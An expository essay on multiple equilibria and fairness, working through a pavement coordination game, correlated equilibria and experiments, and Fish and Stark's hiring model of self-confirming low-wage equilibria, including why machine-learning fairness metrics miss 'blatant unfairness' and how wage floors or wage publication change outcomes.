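# Multiple equilibria and fairness: judging an unfair equilibrium and changing the game that produces it

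## What several equilibria are, and what a fairness judgement can be about

In game theory, a game is any situation in which what a person gets depends on what other people do as well. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that keeps going once people have fallen into it, and many games have more than one. Some equilibria leave one person or group with much less than another. This can happen with wages, hiring practices, the division of a shared gain, and customs about who gives way to whom. If a market or a custom could have settled differently, people who do badly out of it have a reason to ask why they should put up with it. But sometimes none of the alternatives is fair, and then the remedy, if there is one, is to change the game.

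In game theory, a game has players, strategies and payoffs. A strategy is a player's full plan of what to do, and a payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. The standard notion of equilibrium comes from the mathematician John Nash. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody gains by changing their own strategy alone. The definition does not depend on whether the players like or deserve the result.

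When two drivers approach each other on a road, each can keep to their own left or their own right. If they make the same choice, they pass safely and get 1 each; if not, they crash and get 0 each. "Everyone keeps left" is an equilibrium because a driver who alone switches to the right will crash, and "everyone keeps right" is an equilibrium for the same reason. *Discussing the game theory of walking/driving in class* (2015) describes two student volunteers who walked towards each other and very quickly settled into one of these patterns. Equilibrium selection is economists' term for whatever makes players settle on one of several equilibria, such as history, custom or a public signal. The British keep left and the French keep right, and drivers in neither country have grounds to call their rule unfair, since every driver gets the same payoff under either rule.

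Both rules are also efficient. An outcome is efficient (or Pareto efficient) when no other available outcome makes someone better off and nobody worse off. A crash is inefficient because both drivers would be better off passing safely.

We learn very little about a convention's merits from the fact that it is one equilibrium among several. In a message to the Cypherpunks mailing list, *game theory* (1996), Wei Dai wrote that it is easy to call present social conventions an equilibrium of some game, but that one would want to know the entire set of equilibria, why people are in this one, and how a change in the game would change the set. Dai doubted that game theory would soon answer these questions for a whole society. For a game with two players and two actions, they can be worked out by hand.

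### Two people on a narrow pavement

Two people meet on a pavement too narrow for both. Each can go or step aside. If one goes and the other steps aside, the one who goes gets 2 and the one who steps aside gets 1. If both go they block each other, and if both step aside they dither, and in either case both get 0. Suppose that one of them is visibly taller. The taller person's payoff stands first in each cell:

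| | Shorter goes | Shorter steps aside |
|---|---|---|
| Taller goes | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Taller steps aside | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

"The taller goes first" is an equilibrium because the shorter person would drop from 1 to 0 by going, and the taller would drop from 2 to 0 by stepping aside. "The shorter goes first" is also an equilibrium, with the payoffs swapped.

There is one more equilibrium, in which both people choose at random, which game theorists call using a mixed strategy. Suppose the other person goes with probability q. Going yields 2 whenever they step aside, so 2(1 − q) on average, and stepping aside yields 1 whenever they go, so q on average. A person will choose at random only if the two options are equally good, which means 2(1 − q) = q, or q = 2/3. If each goes with probability 2/3, neither can gain by doing anything else, and each expects a payoff of 2/3. The payoff is low because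 they fail to get past each other more than half the time. Both go with probability 4/9, and both step aside with probability 1/9.

Someone who calls the taller-first custom unfair might mean that one person gets twice as much as the other, or that height is no reason to give anyone priority. Both complaints apply equally to the shorter-first custom. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Evaluating institutions and outcomes* takes impartiality as the starting point for such judgements, which means that the same standard applies if the two people swap places. Someone could still defend shorter-first on the ground that tall people have other advantages and ought to give some of them back. That may be right, but it depends on facts about tall people's lives that the unfairness of taller-first doesn't establish.

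Random play treats the two people equally, but both do worse under it than under either custom. Even the person who always steps aside gets 1 per meeting, compared with an average of 2/3 under random play, so a short person who won equality in this form would lose an average of a third of a point per meeting. The single meeting therefore has exactly three equilibria, and none of them is both equal and efficient.

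When the pavement has many walkers, a person who is taller than a share h of the others goes first in that share of meetings under taller-first, and so expects a payoff of 1 + h. The shortest person gets 1 every time and the tallest gets 2. A person of median height averages 1.5, which is also the average over everybody. No payoff is wasted under this custom, so any complaint has to be about how the payoffs are distributed.

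### Taking turns

Dai later used a similar pavement example to criticise *The Origins of Unfairness* (2021), in which the philosopher Cailin O'Connor of UC Irvine explains how customs that favour one social group can emerge as people learn to bargain, and recommends activism to shift such customs. Dai objected that there may be no fair equilibrium to shift to, or none that is both fair and efficient, unless one goes outside the game, for instance by redistributing income. The arithmetic above supports this objection for a single meeting on the pavement. *Equity, Envy and Efficiency under Asymmetric Information* (De Clippel, 2004) proves a similar result in a different setting. It counts a rule for allocating goods as fair if the rule is efficient and nobody prefers another person's share to their own, and shows that when traders hold different information there may be no such rule, even in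 otherwise well-behaved economies.

In reply to Dai, one reader proposed that the taller person step aside on even-numbered days and the shorter on odd-numbered ones. Each then gets 2 on about half the days and 1 on the rest, or about 1.5 on average, though the taller person comes out very slightly ahead because seven months have 31 days. A coin toss that both people can see would work as well, with the taller going on heads and the shorter on tails. Before the toss, both expect 1.5. After it, the loser gets 1 by stepping aside and 0 by going, and so does better by respecting the result.

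The general idea is the correlated equilibrium, which goes back to Robert Aumann's *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (1974), where players can base their choices on events outside the game. Forges and Ray (2024), in a retrospective that shares Aumann's title, define a correlated equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of a larger game, which consists of the original game plus a device that gives each player some information before they act. The device leaves the actions and payoffs unchanged but makes new strategies possible, such as "go on heads, step aside on tails". Changing a game means altering its available actions, payoffs, information, outside options or participants, so adding a calendar or a coin changes the game by altering the players' information. Dai and the reader who proposed the calendar were both right, because Dai was describing the pavement without one.

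A public coin can only randomize among the equilibria a game already has. Private signals can do more, as in an example of Aumann's that Forges and Ray retell. The game's best Nash equilibrium gives each of two players about 4.67. A device then picks A, B or C with equal chances, and the first player learns only whether it picked A, the second only whether it picked C. With the right plans, the players get 7 and 2 after A, 6 and 6 after B, and 2 and 7 after C, an average of 5 each. This depends on each player learning only part of the result. If the first player knew that the device had picked B, they would deviate to get 7 instead of 6, and the plans would no longer be an equilibrium.

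In the pavement example, following the calendar takes effort, as its proposer admitted, because people have to remember the date and stepping aside is mostly habit. Dai replied that one could assume, for the sake of argument, that this effort is not small. Suppose checking the date reduces a person's payoff by c per meeting, so that people who follow the calendar get 1.5 − c. Someone who stops checking and always goes gets 2 on their own days and 0 on the others, an average of 1. So people will keep checking only if c is at most 1/2. Below that threshold, the calendar is an equilibrium, both people do equally well, and neither lopsided custom is better for both of them. If c is above 1/2, the calendar is no longer an equilibrium, and Dai's objection applies again.

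Taking turns also requires the same choice to come up again. The essay *battle of the sexes how to solve any solvable dispute* gives the example of a couple deciding where to live when their careers are rooted in different cities. They can't alternate between cities from day to day. They could toss a coin, but then one of them loses for good.

### What people do in the laboratory

Economists call games with the pavement's structure Battle of the Sexes, and they have run many experiments on them. *Repeated battle of the sexes*, a small demonstration, used the payoffs above. Thirteen pairs played six rounds, and players averaged 5.42 points. Random play would give 4 points and perfect turn-taking 9. One pair reached 9 points each.

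Duffy, Lai and Lim (2016), in *Coordination via correlation*, tested the idea in a full-scale experiment with 214 students in Hong Kong. In their version, two players each chose X or Y, and both got 0 unless their choices matched. If both chose X, the "Red" player got 9 and the "Blue" player 3; if both chose Y, the payoffs were reversed. Everyone played 60 rounds, some with a randomly chosen person from their group each round and others with the same partner throughout. Before each round, some saw a computer announce X or Y with equal probability, some saw it announce one of two meaningless symbols, and some saw nothing.

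Among people who kept changing partners, those who saw the lettered announcement coordinated in 91 per cent of rounds, against 58 per cent with the symbols and 55 per cent with no announcement. A calendar would probably help strangers little, because an even-numbered day is more like a symbol than an instruction, and they would first have to agree on what it means for the taller person. People with a fixed partner hardly needed a signal. They coordinated in 87 per cent of rounds without one, often by taking turns, and five of the nine pairs split their last ten rounds five and five. Zhao (2021), in *Taking Turns in Continuous Time*, found that a regular signal with no bearing on payoffs greatly helped players to alternate when they could change their choice at any moment. So a calendar may well suit neighbours who meet every morning.

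The groups without announcements are the most instructive for fairness. With random play, people would be expected to coordinate in 37.5 per cent of rounds. These groups did better, partly because some of them drifted into a custom that favoured one colour. In four of the nine groups, more than 85 per cent of the successful rounds ended in Red's preferred outcome, although the computer had assigned the colours at random. The group that coordinated most often, in 84 per cent of rounds, never reached Blue's preferred outcome. Its Red players averaged about 7.6 points a round and its Blue players about 2.5, which is still slightly more than the 2.25 that each side could expect from random play.

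The coin toss has a weakness, which is that people with equal chances beforehand still end up with unequal payoffs. A player who cares only about their own payoff will not mind. Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018), in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, cite the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that the white line down the middle of a road could stray a long way to one side before the disadvantaged drivers gained by ignoring it. But many people dislike getting less than others. In a common model, a person who gets 1 while the other gets 2 subtracts α × (2 − 1) from their own payoff, where α measures how much they dislike being behind. Stepping aside is then worth 1 − α, so anyone with an α above 1 would rather block the pavement and leave both with nothing.

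Anbarcı and colleagues tested this on 288 people in Istanbul, mostly students. A computer recommended one of the two lopsided equilibria at random. In the least unequal game, where the lucky player stood to get 10 and the unlucky one 7, unlucky players complied 84 per cent of the time, but when the payoffs were 13 and 1, they complied only 41 per cent of the time. The lucky players nearly always complied, so the unlucky ones who refused were mostly giving up money to stop someone else from getting more. The payoffs in the pavement model fall between those of two other games in the experiment, where compliance was 67 and 79 per cent, so a fair coin would probably get most people, but not all, past each other.

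These refusals also complicate the theory, because if people mind unfairness enough to act on it, the payoffs in the table are not their real payoffs. An outcome that would be an equilibrium if they cared only about money may then not be one.

### The outcome, the way it came about, and the game

CORE Econ distinguishes two kinds of fairness judgement. A substantive judgement is based only on the allocation, meaning who has how much income, happiness or freedom. A procedural judgement is based on how the allocation came about. In the textbook's example, An picks up a $100 bill in the street and offers Bai half. The split seems fair until one learns that Bai had threatened An, even though the allocation is the same either way.

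CORE Econ counts the rules of the game as part of the procedure. For games with several equilibria, it helps to separate the rules from the history that led people to one equilibrium rather than another, because the two call for different remedies. In the pavement example, a complaint about the outcome is that one person gets 2 and the other 1. A complaint about the history might be that tall people once shoved everyone else aside, and others kept yielding after the shoving stopped. The definition of an equilibrium allows a custom that began in violence to persist without it. A complaint about the game is that the pavement is so narrow that no equilibrium of a single meeting is both equal and efficient.

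These judgements can conflict. The coin toss is an even-handed procedure, but its result is unequal each time. Random play gives equal expected payoffs but wastes most of the possible gain. The philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, which asks people to choose institutions without knowing which position they would occupy, doesn't settle the matter by itself. Behind the veil, taller-first and the coin both give an average of 1.5, so someone who considers only averages has no reason to prefer the coin. Looking to the worst position, as Rawls did, gives a clear reason to prefer it, because the shortest person gets 1 at every meeting for life under taller-first but averages close to 1.5 over many meetings under the coin.

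People's sense of fairness may not be an independent check on an equilibrium, because it can help sustain that equilibrium. *Fairness and Redistribution* (Di Tella and Dubra, 2013) discusses a model by the economists Alberto Alesina and George-Marios Angeletos in which two identical societies can end up with very different taxes and beliefs. One has low taxes and believes that incomes are fair because effort matters, while the other has high taxes and believes that incomes are unfair because luck matters. If the same people could have come to hold either belief, their approval of what they have is weak evidence that it is fair.

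### Ways to change a game

Persuading a town to switch from taller-first to shorter-first moves people between equilibria of the same game, which is different from changing the game itself. Brandenburger and Nalebuff (2009), in *Right Game*, advise companies to change the game by altering who competes, what value each player brings, and which rules and tactics they use. For questions of fairness, a slightly different list of things to change is more useful: actions, participants, outside options, payoffs and information.

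The town could widen the pavement so that people can walk past each other, a new action that gives both of them 2. It could change who takes part or who meets whom. When the Hong Kong students had no signal to go by, they did far better with a regular partner than with a series of strangers. The town could also improve someone's outside option, which is what a player gets if the present deal falls through. If a parallel street opens that is worth 1.2 to anyone who takes it, a short person no longer has to stay and accept a payoff of 1.

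Changing the payoffs is an obvious remedy, but its effects are easy to misjudge. If the town fines tall people 1 for going first, taller-first gives both walkers 1 and the town collects 1. It is still an equilibrium, because a tall person who steps aside while the short one also steps aside gets 0. Only a fine above 2 breaks the custom. Tall people then always step aside, and the only remaining equilibrium is shorter-first, which is just as lopsided. A payment of half a point from whoever goes first to whoever steps aside works much better. Both customs remain equilibria, but each now gives both people 1.5, so nobody has reason to care which one the town follows.

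Information can be a signal, such as a coin toss, a calendar or a traffic light, or it can show people something that their own behaviour keeps hidden. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player does the best they can given their beliefs, but those beliefs only have to be right about what players actually observe. A hiring market can therefore stay at low wages because nobody sees what would happen if someone asked for more.

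## A hiring market where low wages persist because everyone expects them

Fish and Stark (2022), in *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair*, give a small model of such a market. They begin with two scenarios. In one, a firm and a job candidate both believe that the candidate has few chances elsewhere, so the firm offers a low wage and the candidate takes it. In the other, the candidate has the same qualifications and only the beliefs differ. Both sides think many employers would gladly hire the candidate, so the firm makes an offer quickly and pays more. Fish and Stark use the scenarios as a thought experiment and admit that a real case would be extremely hard to find.

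### The game

The firm offers a wage w between 0 and 3, and the candidate accepts or refuses. If the candidate accepts, the firm gets 2 − w and the candidate gets w − 1. Both sides start out in need, because the firm loses 1 from having an empty post and the candidate loses 1 from having no job. One can think of the job as producing 3, of which the candidate takes w and the firm keeps the rest. After subtracting 1 from each side for its initial need, the surplus, which is the total gain the two sides create by making a deal and then have to divide, is 1 whatever the wage: (2 − w) + (w − 1) = 1.

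Candidates break even at a wage of 1 and firms at a wage of 2, so each hire creates a surplus of 1. A wage of 1.5 divides the surplus evenly, with 0.5 for each side. A wage of 0.5 gives the firm 1.5 and the candidate −0.5. The firm then takes more than the whole surplus, and the candidate has a job but is still in need.

If the candidate refuses, the firm hires someone else and the candidate finds work elsewhere, both at wages the market determines. Each side's payoff follows from the same formula as before. Fish and Stark model the market as a third player that always does the same thing and has no payoffs of its own. Suppose the market wage is 1.5. A candidate who turned down a wage of 0.5 would then get a payoff of 0.5 instead of −0.5, so anyone who knew this would refuse.

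Both wages are efficient, since the payoffs add up to 1 either way. Moving to the high wage would reduce the firm's payoff from 1.5 to 0.5, so Fish and Stark's claim that the firm and the candidate would both still benefit from the move is true only in the sense that both would end up above zero. The complaint about the low wage has to be about how the payoffs are divided, as with the taller-first custom on the pavement.

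### Why nobody finds out

A Nash equilibrium can't explain why a candidate accepts 0.5 in a market that pays 1.5, because the candidate would gain by refusing. Fish and Stark therefore use the self-confirming equilibrium. In this equilibrium, which Levine and Fudenberg (1993) define in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, players' beliefs have to be correct only along the path of play, the points that players actually reach. A Nash equilibrium also requires correct beliefs at the points nobody reaches.

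In the hiring game, any wage w from 0 to 3 can be a self-confirming equilibrium, whatever the market would really pay. Suppose the candidate believes the market would pay w, while the firm believes the candidate will refuse anything below w and that hiring someone else would cost 3. For the candidate, accepting w is at least as good as refusing. For the firm, offering more than w would waste money. If it offered less, it would expect a refusal and a payoff of 2 − 3 = −1, which is no better than 2 − w. So the firm offers w and the candidate accepts. Both sides see what they expected, and because the candidate accepted, neither side observes what the market would have paid.

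The firm's belief that a replacement would cost 3 is extreme, but it's needed only so that one argument covers every wage. For a wage of 0.5, the firm only has to believe that a replacement would cost at least 0.5. It could even know that the market pays 1.5. If it also correctly expects this candidate to accept 0.5, it will offer 0.5. So only the candidate has to be mistaken, and telling the firm the true market wage wouldn't change its offer.

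*Non-Nash Probabilistic Equilibria* (Battigalli, 2026) gives a simpler example of the same trap. A player can take a safe action that always pays 2, or a risky one that pays 3 if the other player goes right and 0 if the other goes left. The safe action corresponds to a candidate accepting an offer. The other player always does better by going right, so in the only Nash equilibrium the first player takes the risk and gets 3. But a first player who puts the chance of "right" below two-thirds will prefer the safe 2. If they see only their own payoff, they will see a 2 every time and have no reason to change their mind.

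Candidates don't overestimate the market wage for long. One who believes the market pays 2 when it pays 1.5 will refuse an offer of 1.7, end up with 1.5 and correct the belief. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, draw the same contrast for economic policy. A government that adopts a bad policy because of a false belief will eventually see from the results that the belief was false, but if a false belief keeps it from trying a good policy, it gets no such evidence and the mistake can last indefinitely.

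A firm, by contrast, finds out if it underestimates the cost of a replacement, because its offer is too low and gets refused. If it overestimates the cost, it goes on paying too much. The errors that last are therefore candidates' underestimates of what they could earn elsewhere and firms' overestimates of what a replacement would cost. But firms hire far more often than most people look for work, so they have more chances to discover their error. Fudenberg and Levine similarly doubt that companies keep charging the wrong price out of ignorance, because companies get so much feedback about pricing. If they are right, mistakes that keep wages down will probably last longer than mistakes that keep wages up.

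A candidate could test the market by refusing a low offer. Suppose someone is offered 0.5 and thinks that refusing will lead to a wage of 1.5 with probability p and to nothing otherwise. Refusing brings an average wage of 1.5p, so a person looking for a single job will refuse only if p is above 1/3. A person who expects to look for n such jobs, in a market that stays the same, can use what they learn from the first refusal in every later search. Refusing once is then worth it if p is above 1/(2n + 1), which for ten jobs is just under 5 per cent. This fits a general result described by Fudenberg and Levine. Patient players experiment enough to correct false beliefs about what would happen if they themselves acted differently, while impatient ones may never do so. However, people change jobs a limited number of times, and someone with rent to pay may not be able to afford even one refusal.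 The person who refuses also bears the whole cost, although other candidates could learn from the result.

In Fudenberg and Levine's article, the best evidence of how much such mistakes matter in practice comes from the ultimatum game. It has the same form as the hiring game, in that one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. Responders who refuse a low offer give up money knowingly, while proposers lose money unknowingly when a different offer would have earned them more. The proposers' losses were three to five times as large as the responders'. So people can be badly wrong about moves they haven't tried, even with money at stake. But subjects in these experiments usually play only about ten rounds, and the mistaken party is the one who makes the offer, not the one who receives it as in the hiring market.

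The candidate can't work out the market wage by reasoning about payoffs, because Fish and Stark's market has no payoffs from which to predict anything. In other games, such reasoning can help. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) narrows down the self-confirming equilibria by assuming that players know one another's payoffs and use them to predict what others would do. This rules out some false beliefs, such as fear of a threat that the other player would never want to carry out. A real candidate could reason that other firms would gain from hiring them at any wage below 2, but this wouldn't tell them whether those firms would pay 1.9 or 0.5.

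### What makes the low wage blatantly unfair

Fish and Stark define blatant unfairness for two-player games in which both players know the rules and each other's payoffs. An equilibrium is blatantly unfair to a player who gets zero or less when another equilibrium would give both players more than zero. The wage of 0.5 meets this definition because it leaves the candidate with −0.5, while the wage of 1.5, also a self-confirming equilibrium, gives both sides 0.5.

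The definition covers only gross unfairness. An equilibrium that doesn't meet it may still be unfair, and so may the better equilibrium used to show that another is grossly unfair. Fish and Stark compare their approach to that of computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim, who defined "blatant non-privacy" for databases without first defining privacy.

The philosophical basis is relational equality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes distributive egalitarians, who want individuals to have equal shares of some good, from relational egalitarians, who want communities whose members stand as equals, without hierarchy or exploitation. Fish and Stark follow the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who wrote in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) that the aim of egalitarian justice is "to end oppression, which by definition is socially imposed". Anderson objects that theories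 of equal shares ignore the standing of some people, such as those who care for relatives without pay, and have the state pry into who deserves help.

Several features of the definition follow from this. Its threshold is absolute because a candidate can be in need even when everyone else is equally badly off. It applies to the whole equilibrium, including both sides' behaviour, because its subject is a relationship. It doesn't require showing that the candidate is skilled or hard-working enough to deserve better, because Anderson rejects that sort of inquiry. The definition includes the other equilibrium to show that the bad outcome comes from how the two sides deal with each other. Necessity doesn't excuse that outcome if two self-interested parties could both have done better.

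This definition is a reasonable translation of Anderson into game theory, but it loses much. An offer of 2.5 gives the candidate 1.5 and the firm −0.5, so under the definition that equilibrium is blatantly unfair to the firm. Fish and Stark notice the symmetry but set it aside because a firm may not count as a moral agent. That may be true, but it isn't part of the definition, which includes nothing about rank or power. A relational egalitarian would presumably want to know who can give orders to whom once the candidate has taken the job, and the game ends before that point.

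### One offer, two verdicts

The same offer can belong to an unfair equilibrium and to an unobjectionable one. Suppose again that the market pays 1.5 and the firm offers 0.5. If the candidate believes the market also pays 0.5, the candidate accepts and gets −0.5. If both sides know the true wage, the candidate refuses, and both get their market payoff of 0.5. The firm then has no reason to raise its offer, because hiring this candidate at 1.5 is no better than hiring someone else at 1.5. So an offer of 0.5 is part of a Nash equilibrium in which nobody ends up in need.

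Fish and Stark conclude that one can't tell whether a hiring policy is unfair by looking only at the offers, and that it is hard to put all the blame on the firm, since it does the same thing in both cases. The argument about blame works well for a firm that shares the candidate's mistake, but less well for one that knows the market pays 1.5 and keeps quiet because it expects the candidate to settle for 0.5. That firm's offers look the same from outside, but its behaviour is much harder to excuse.

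Their conclusion matters for research on fairness in machine learning, where many measures of fairness apply to a classifier, a rule that turns facts about a person into a decision. In this market, the classifier turns a candidate's characteristics into a wage offer. Suppose every candidate would create the same surplus and the firm offers each of them 0.5. If they all believe they can't do better elsewhere, they all accept, and each ends up with −0.5.

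This policy satisfies statistical parity, which requires offers to have the same distribution in every social group, and equalized odds, which requires the same distribution across groups among people with the same true qualifications. It satisfies individual fairness, which allows two people's treatment to differ only as much as they differ in relevant respects, because it treats everyone the same. It also passes the test in causal versions of fairness, since nobody's offer would change if they had belonged to another group. The policy involves neither of economists' two standard kinds of discrimination. The firm doesn't dislike any group, and it doesn't practice statistical discrimination, which means treating individuals differently because of beliefs about their group's average.

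Fish and Stark prove this for a broad class of two-player games. If such a game has a blatantly unfair equilibrium, then for each fairness test they consider, a firm can follow a rule that passes the test and still play that equilibrium with at least one person. For most of the tests, the proof uses a rule that treats everyone in the same bad way. One exception is sufficiency, which requires people who receive the same decision to be equally qualified regardless of group. When qualifications vary, making everyone the same offer usually fails this test, so Fish and Stark assign a different offer to each level of qualification and make one of them the bad offer.

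Fish and Stark say the proof isn't difficult. Measures that compare people with one another can't show that all of them are doing badly, just as a test of whether a class got equal marks can't show that everybody failed. But not all distributive ideas of equality fail. As Fish and Stark acknowledge, a rule that maximizes the smallest share of the surplus would force an even split and so rule out the wage of 0.5. Their own definition also depends entirely on payoffs. The more serious problem for these measures is that they give two verdicts on one offer, which adding a minimum acceptable offer wouldn't fix. A measure that applied to what candidates finally receive would avoid this problem.

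### When the market really does pay little

So far the market wage has been 1.5, and the candidate's problem has been ignorance. Now suppose the true market wage is 0.5 and both sides know it. The firm offers 0.5, and the candidate accepts and gets −0.5. Under Fish and Stark's definition this outcome is still blatantly unfair, because a wage of 1.5 remains a self-confirming equilibrium. But a firm will pay 1.5 in this market only if it wrongly believes it has to. In Fish and Stark's words, the firm "deludes itself". Because the candidate accepts the offer, the firm never observes the market and so doesn't discover its error.

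Fish and Stark call it counterintuitive that correct beliefs can be blatantly unfair, but they don't recommend deluding the firm. They write that calling one equilibrium blatantly unfair does not make the other one fair, and that the right response might be to change the underlying market conditions. They don't explain what is wrong with the deluded equilibrium, which splits the surplus evenly. One problem is that it's fragile, because the firm would learn from a single refusal that it could have hired someone for 0.5, and a firm that hires often will see refusals. Another is that anyone who wanted to bring the equilibrium about would have to keep deceiving the firm.

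Fish and Stark don't work out what a change in market conditions would achieve, but we can calculate it from their payoffs alone. Let the true market wage be o for both sides, so that a refusal gives the firm 2 − o and the candidate o − 1. The candidate can guarantee at least o − 1 by refusing every offer. The firm can guarantee 2 − o by offering exactly o, because it then pays o whether or not the candidate accepts. These guarantees add up to 1, as do the players' payoffs whatever they do, so one player can get more than their guarantee only if the other gets less. In a Nash equilibrium neither gets less than they could guarantee, so every Nash equilibrium gives the firm 2 − o and the candidate o − 1.

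At o = 0.5, every Nash equilibrium therefore leaves the candidate with −0.5. Since none is better for the candidate, the low wage is no longer blatantly unfair if "equilibrium" means Nash equilibrium. The verdict depends on whether one counts outcomes that exist only because someone holds a mistaken belief. Fish and Stark acknowledge that the choice of equilibrium concept carries great moral weight in their definition. Here, choosing Nash equilibrium has the awkward result that the low wage stops counting as blatantly unfair just when the candidate has no way out.

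By the same reasoning, a candidate accepts a wage below o only if they underestimate what the market offers, and a firm agrees to a wage above o only if it overestimates the cost of a replacement.

| | True market wage 0.5 | True market wage 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs in every Nash equilibrium (firm, candidate) | 1.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Who must be mistaken if the candidate accepts 0.5? | Nobody | The candidate |
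| Who must be mistaken if the candidate accepts 1.5? | The firm | Nobody |
| Is an accepted wage of 0.5 blatantly unfair, counting self-confirming equilibria? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it blatantly unfair, counting only Nash equilibria? | No | It isn't a Nash equilibrium |

The calculation assumes that both sides face the same market wage. If hiring someone else would cost the firm 1.5 but the candidate could earn only 0.5 elsewhere, any wage in between can be a Nash equilibrium. For instance, the candidate might insist on 1.2, which the firm would rather pay than 1.5. Both payoffs are then positive, so a wage of 0.5 is blatantly unfair even though nobody is mistaken. But the candidate's threat to refuse anything lower isn't credible, because if the firm offered 1.1, refusing would give the candidate a payoff of −0.5 instead of 0.1. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium in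 which every threat would be worth carrying out, the firm offers 0.5 and the candidate accepts. Bargaining over several rounds makes more threats credible, and *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* (Kamp and Fish, 2024) uses such threats to derive unequal wages among identical candidates.

### Raising the market wage and making it known

Suppose a government or a wave of new employers raises the true market wage from 0.5 to 1.5. Every Nash equilibrium now gives both sides 0.5, and a candidate who knows about the change will refuse anything less than 1.5. But candidates who have always accepted 0.5 have never seen what the market pays, so they won't notice that it now pays more. For them, an accepted wage of 0.5 is still a self-confirming equilibrium. The higher market wage doesn't change the outcome of the game until some candidate refuses an offer or learns the true wage in another way.

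Publishing wages would be one way to change this. According to Battigalli, a game's self-confirming equilibria are the same as its Nash equilibria if players observe their own payoffs and what they learn about others doesn't depend on their own actions. The hiring game violates the second condition, because only candidates who refuse an offer find out what the market pays. Battigalli gives the example of firms that choose how much to produce. A firm that produces nothing and sees only its own profit learns nothing about its competitors, so it can stay out of a profitable market forever. If it can see the market price, it can work out its competitors' total output whether it produces or not. Similarly, a reliable public record of wages would let candidates learn what the market pays without refusing an offer.

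However, publication alone could make things worse. When the market pays 0.5, a public record confirms the low wage, and any firm that was paying 1.5 by mistake learns the market rate. Candidates already paid 0.5 gain nothing, and the payoff for those at the mistaken firms falls from 0.5 to −0.5. Information is therefore the right remedy when the market pays well and candidates don't know it, but when the market pays badly, someone has to raise the market wage and candidates then have to learn of the increase.

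Like the model, this treats the market wage as separate from the wages that firms offer. In a real market, it consists of what other firms offer. Fish and Stark make this point in discussing their scenarios, where a candidate will have no alternatives if every firm believes the candidate has none. Suppose that all firms pay the same wage, and that anyone who walks away from a deal can find another at that wage without delay or cost. If all firms pay 0.5, the market wage is 0.5. A single firm gains nothing by offering more, and a single candidate gains nothing by refusing. If all firms pay 1.5, the market wage is 1.5, and again nobody gains by deviating. Both are Nash equilibria of the whole market.

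The low wage is then blatantly unfair under Nash equilibrium too, without anyone being deluded. When the whole market moves from one equilibrium to another, one firm and one candidate see only a change in market conditions. Such a move is difficult because all firms would have to make it together, and publishing the going wage would only encourage each firm to keep paying it. The argument also assumes that candidates lose nothing by looking elsewhere. If they lose something by waiting, a firm can offer slightly less than the others and still hire, which makes a high common wage harder to sustain.

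### A wage floor

A legal minimum wage can move all firms at once without anyone having to learn anything. Suppose the minimum is 1.2. A candidate who accepts an offer gets at least 0.2, and so does one who refuses and finds work elsewhere. The candidate therefore gets more than zero in every equilibrium of either kind, and the firm can still get up to 0.8. The minimum doesn't guarantee an even split, and a candidate who underrates a market that pays 1.5 may still settle for 1.2. It also has to cover every employer. If others are exempt and go on paying 0.5, a firm that could hire through one of them would get 1.5 that way, compared with 0.8 from hiring directly at 1.2.

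All of this assumes that someone will hire the candidate. Suppose the firm can also leave the post empty, which gives the firm k and the candidate −1. At a wage floor of m, the firm will hire only if 2 − m is at least k. In Fish and Stark's set-up, an empty post gives the firm −1, so it would pay up to 3 to fill the post, but few real employers need a worker that badly. If an empty post gives the firm 0, it will hire at any floor up to 2. If k is 0.9, because the firm can nearly manage without the worker, it will hire at a floor of 1.1 but not at 1.2. At the 1.2 floor, a candidate who used to get −0.5 at the old wage of 0.5 will have no job and get −1.

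A wage floor therefore helps when it is above 1 and no higher than 2 − k, which is possible only if k is below 1. When k is 1 or more, the firm won't pay any wage that gives the candidate a payoff above zero, so the candidate needs other help, such as a wage subsidy or a different employer. A legislator setting the floor has to know roughly what k is, and can't work it out from the fact that the old equilibrium was blatantly unfair, because the definition of blatant unfairness takes the firm's available actions as given.

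### Where the label gives out

A wage of 1 gives the candidate none of the surplus and can be blatantly unfair, but a firm can rule out that judgment by paying 1.01, which gives the candidate 0.01 and leaves the firm 0.99. This is consistent with Fish and Stark's aim of capturing only the worst cases. But the definition doesn't help with most disputes about pay, which concern people who get something positive and think it too little.

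The verdict also depends on where zero is set on the payoff scale. Game theorists can normally add the same number to all of a player's payoffs because the player's choices stay the same, but here that would affect the verdict. If the candidate's payoff were the wage itself, 0.5 would be positive and the candidate would have no complaint. Fish and Stark therefore assume that there is a level below which a payoff is unacceptable to a player, and that both players agree on that level. This is a strong assumption when an employer and an employee are arguing over what counts as a decent wage.

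The pavement game shows that whether a custom is blatantly unfair can depend on which other equilibria exist. With the original payoffs, the person who steps aside gets 1, so neither custom is blatantly unfair. Now suppose people find a payoff of 1 just tolerable, and subtract 1 from every payoff. Whoever goes first gets 1, whoever steps aside gets 0, and random play gives each an average of −1/3. The taller-first custom is still not blatantly unfair, because no equilibrium gives both people more than 0. If someone introduces a coin that both can see, each expects 0.5 from following it, and the old custom becomes blatantly unfair. People treat each other no worse than before, but they now have an alternative, and it seems right that this should count against the custom.

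People can do very badly without any blatant unfairness if no alternative exists. Fish and Stark extend their definition to many players: an equilibrium is blatantly unfair to someone who gets zero or less if another equilibrium gives that person a positive payoff, and everyone else either gets a positive payoff too or does no worse than before. They then consider a market with one employer and fewer jobs than candidates. Suppose ten people want six jobs that each pay 1.5. The six who are hired get 0.5 and the four who aren't get −1. Any equilibrium that gives one of the four a job takes it from one of the six, who falls to −1. So the outcome is never blatantly unfair, whichever six the employer picks, even if they all come from one social group. The usual measures of group fairness can be used to judge that choice, and Fish and Stark call this the natural setting for them.

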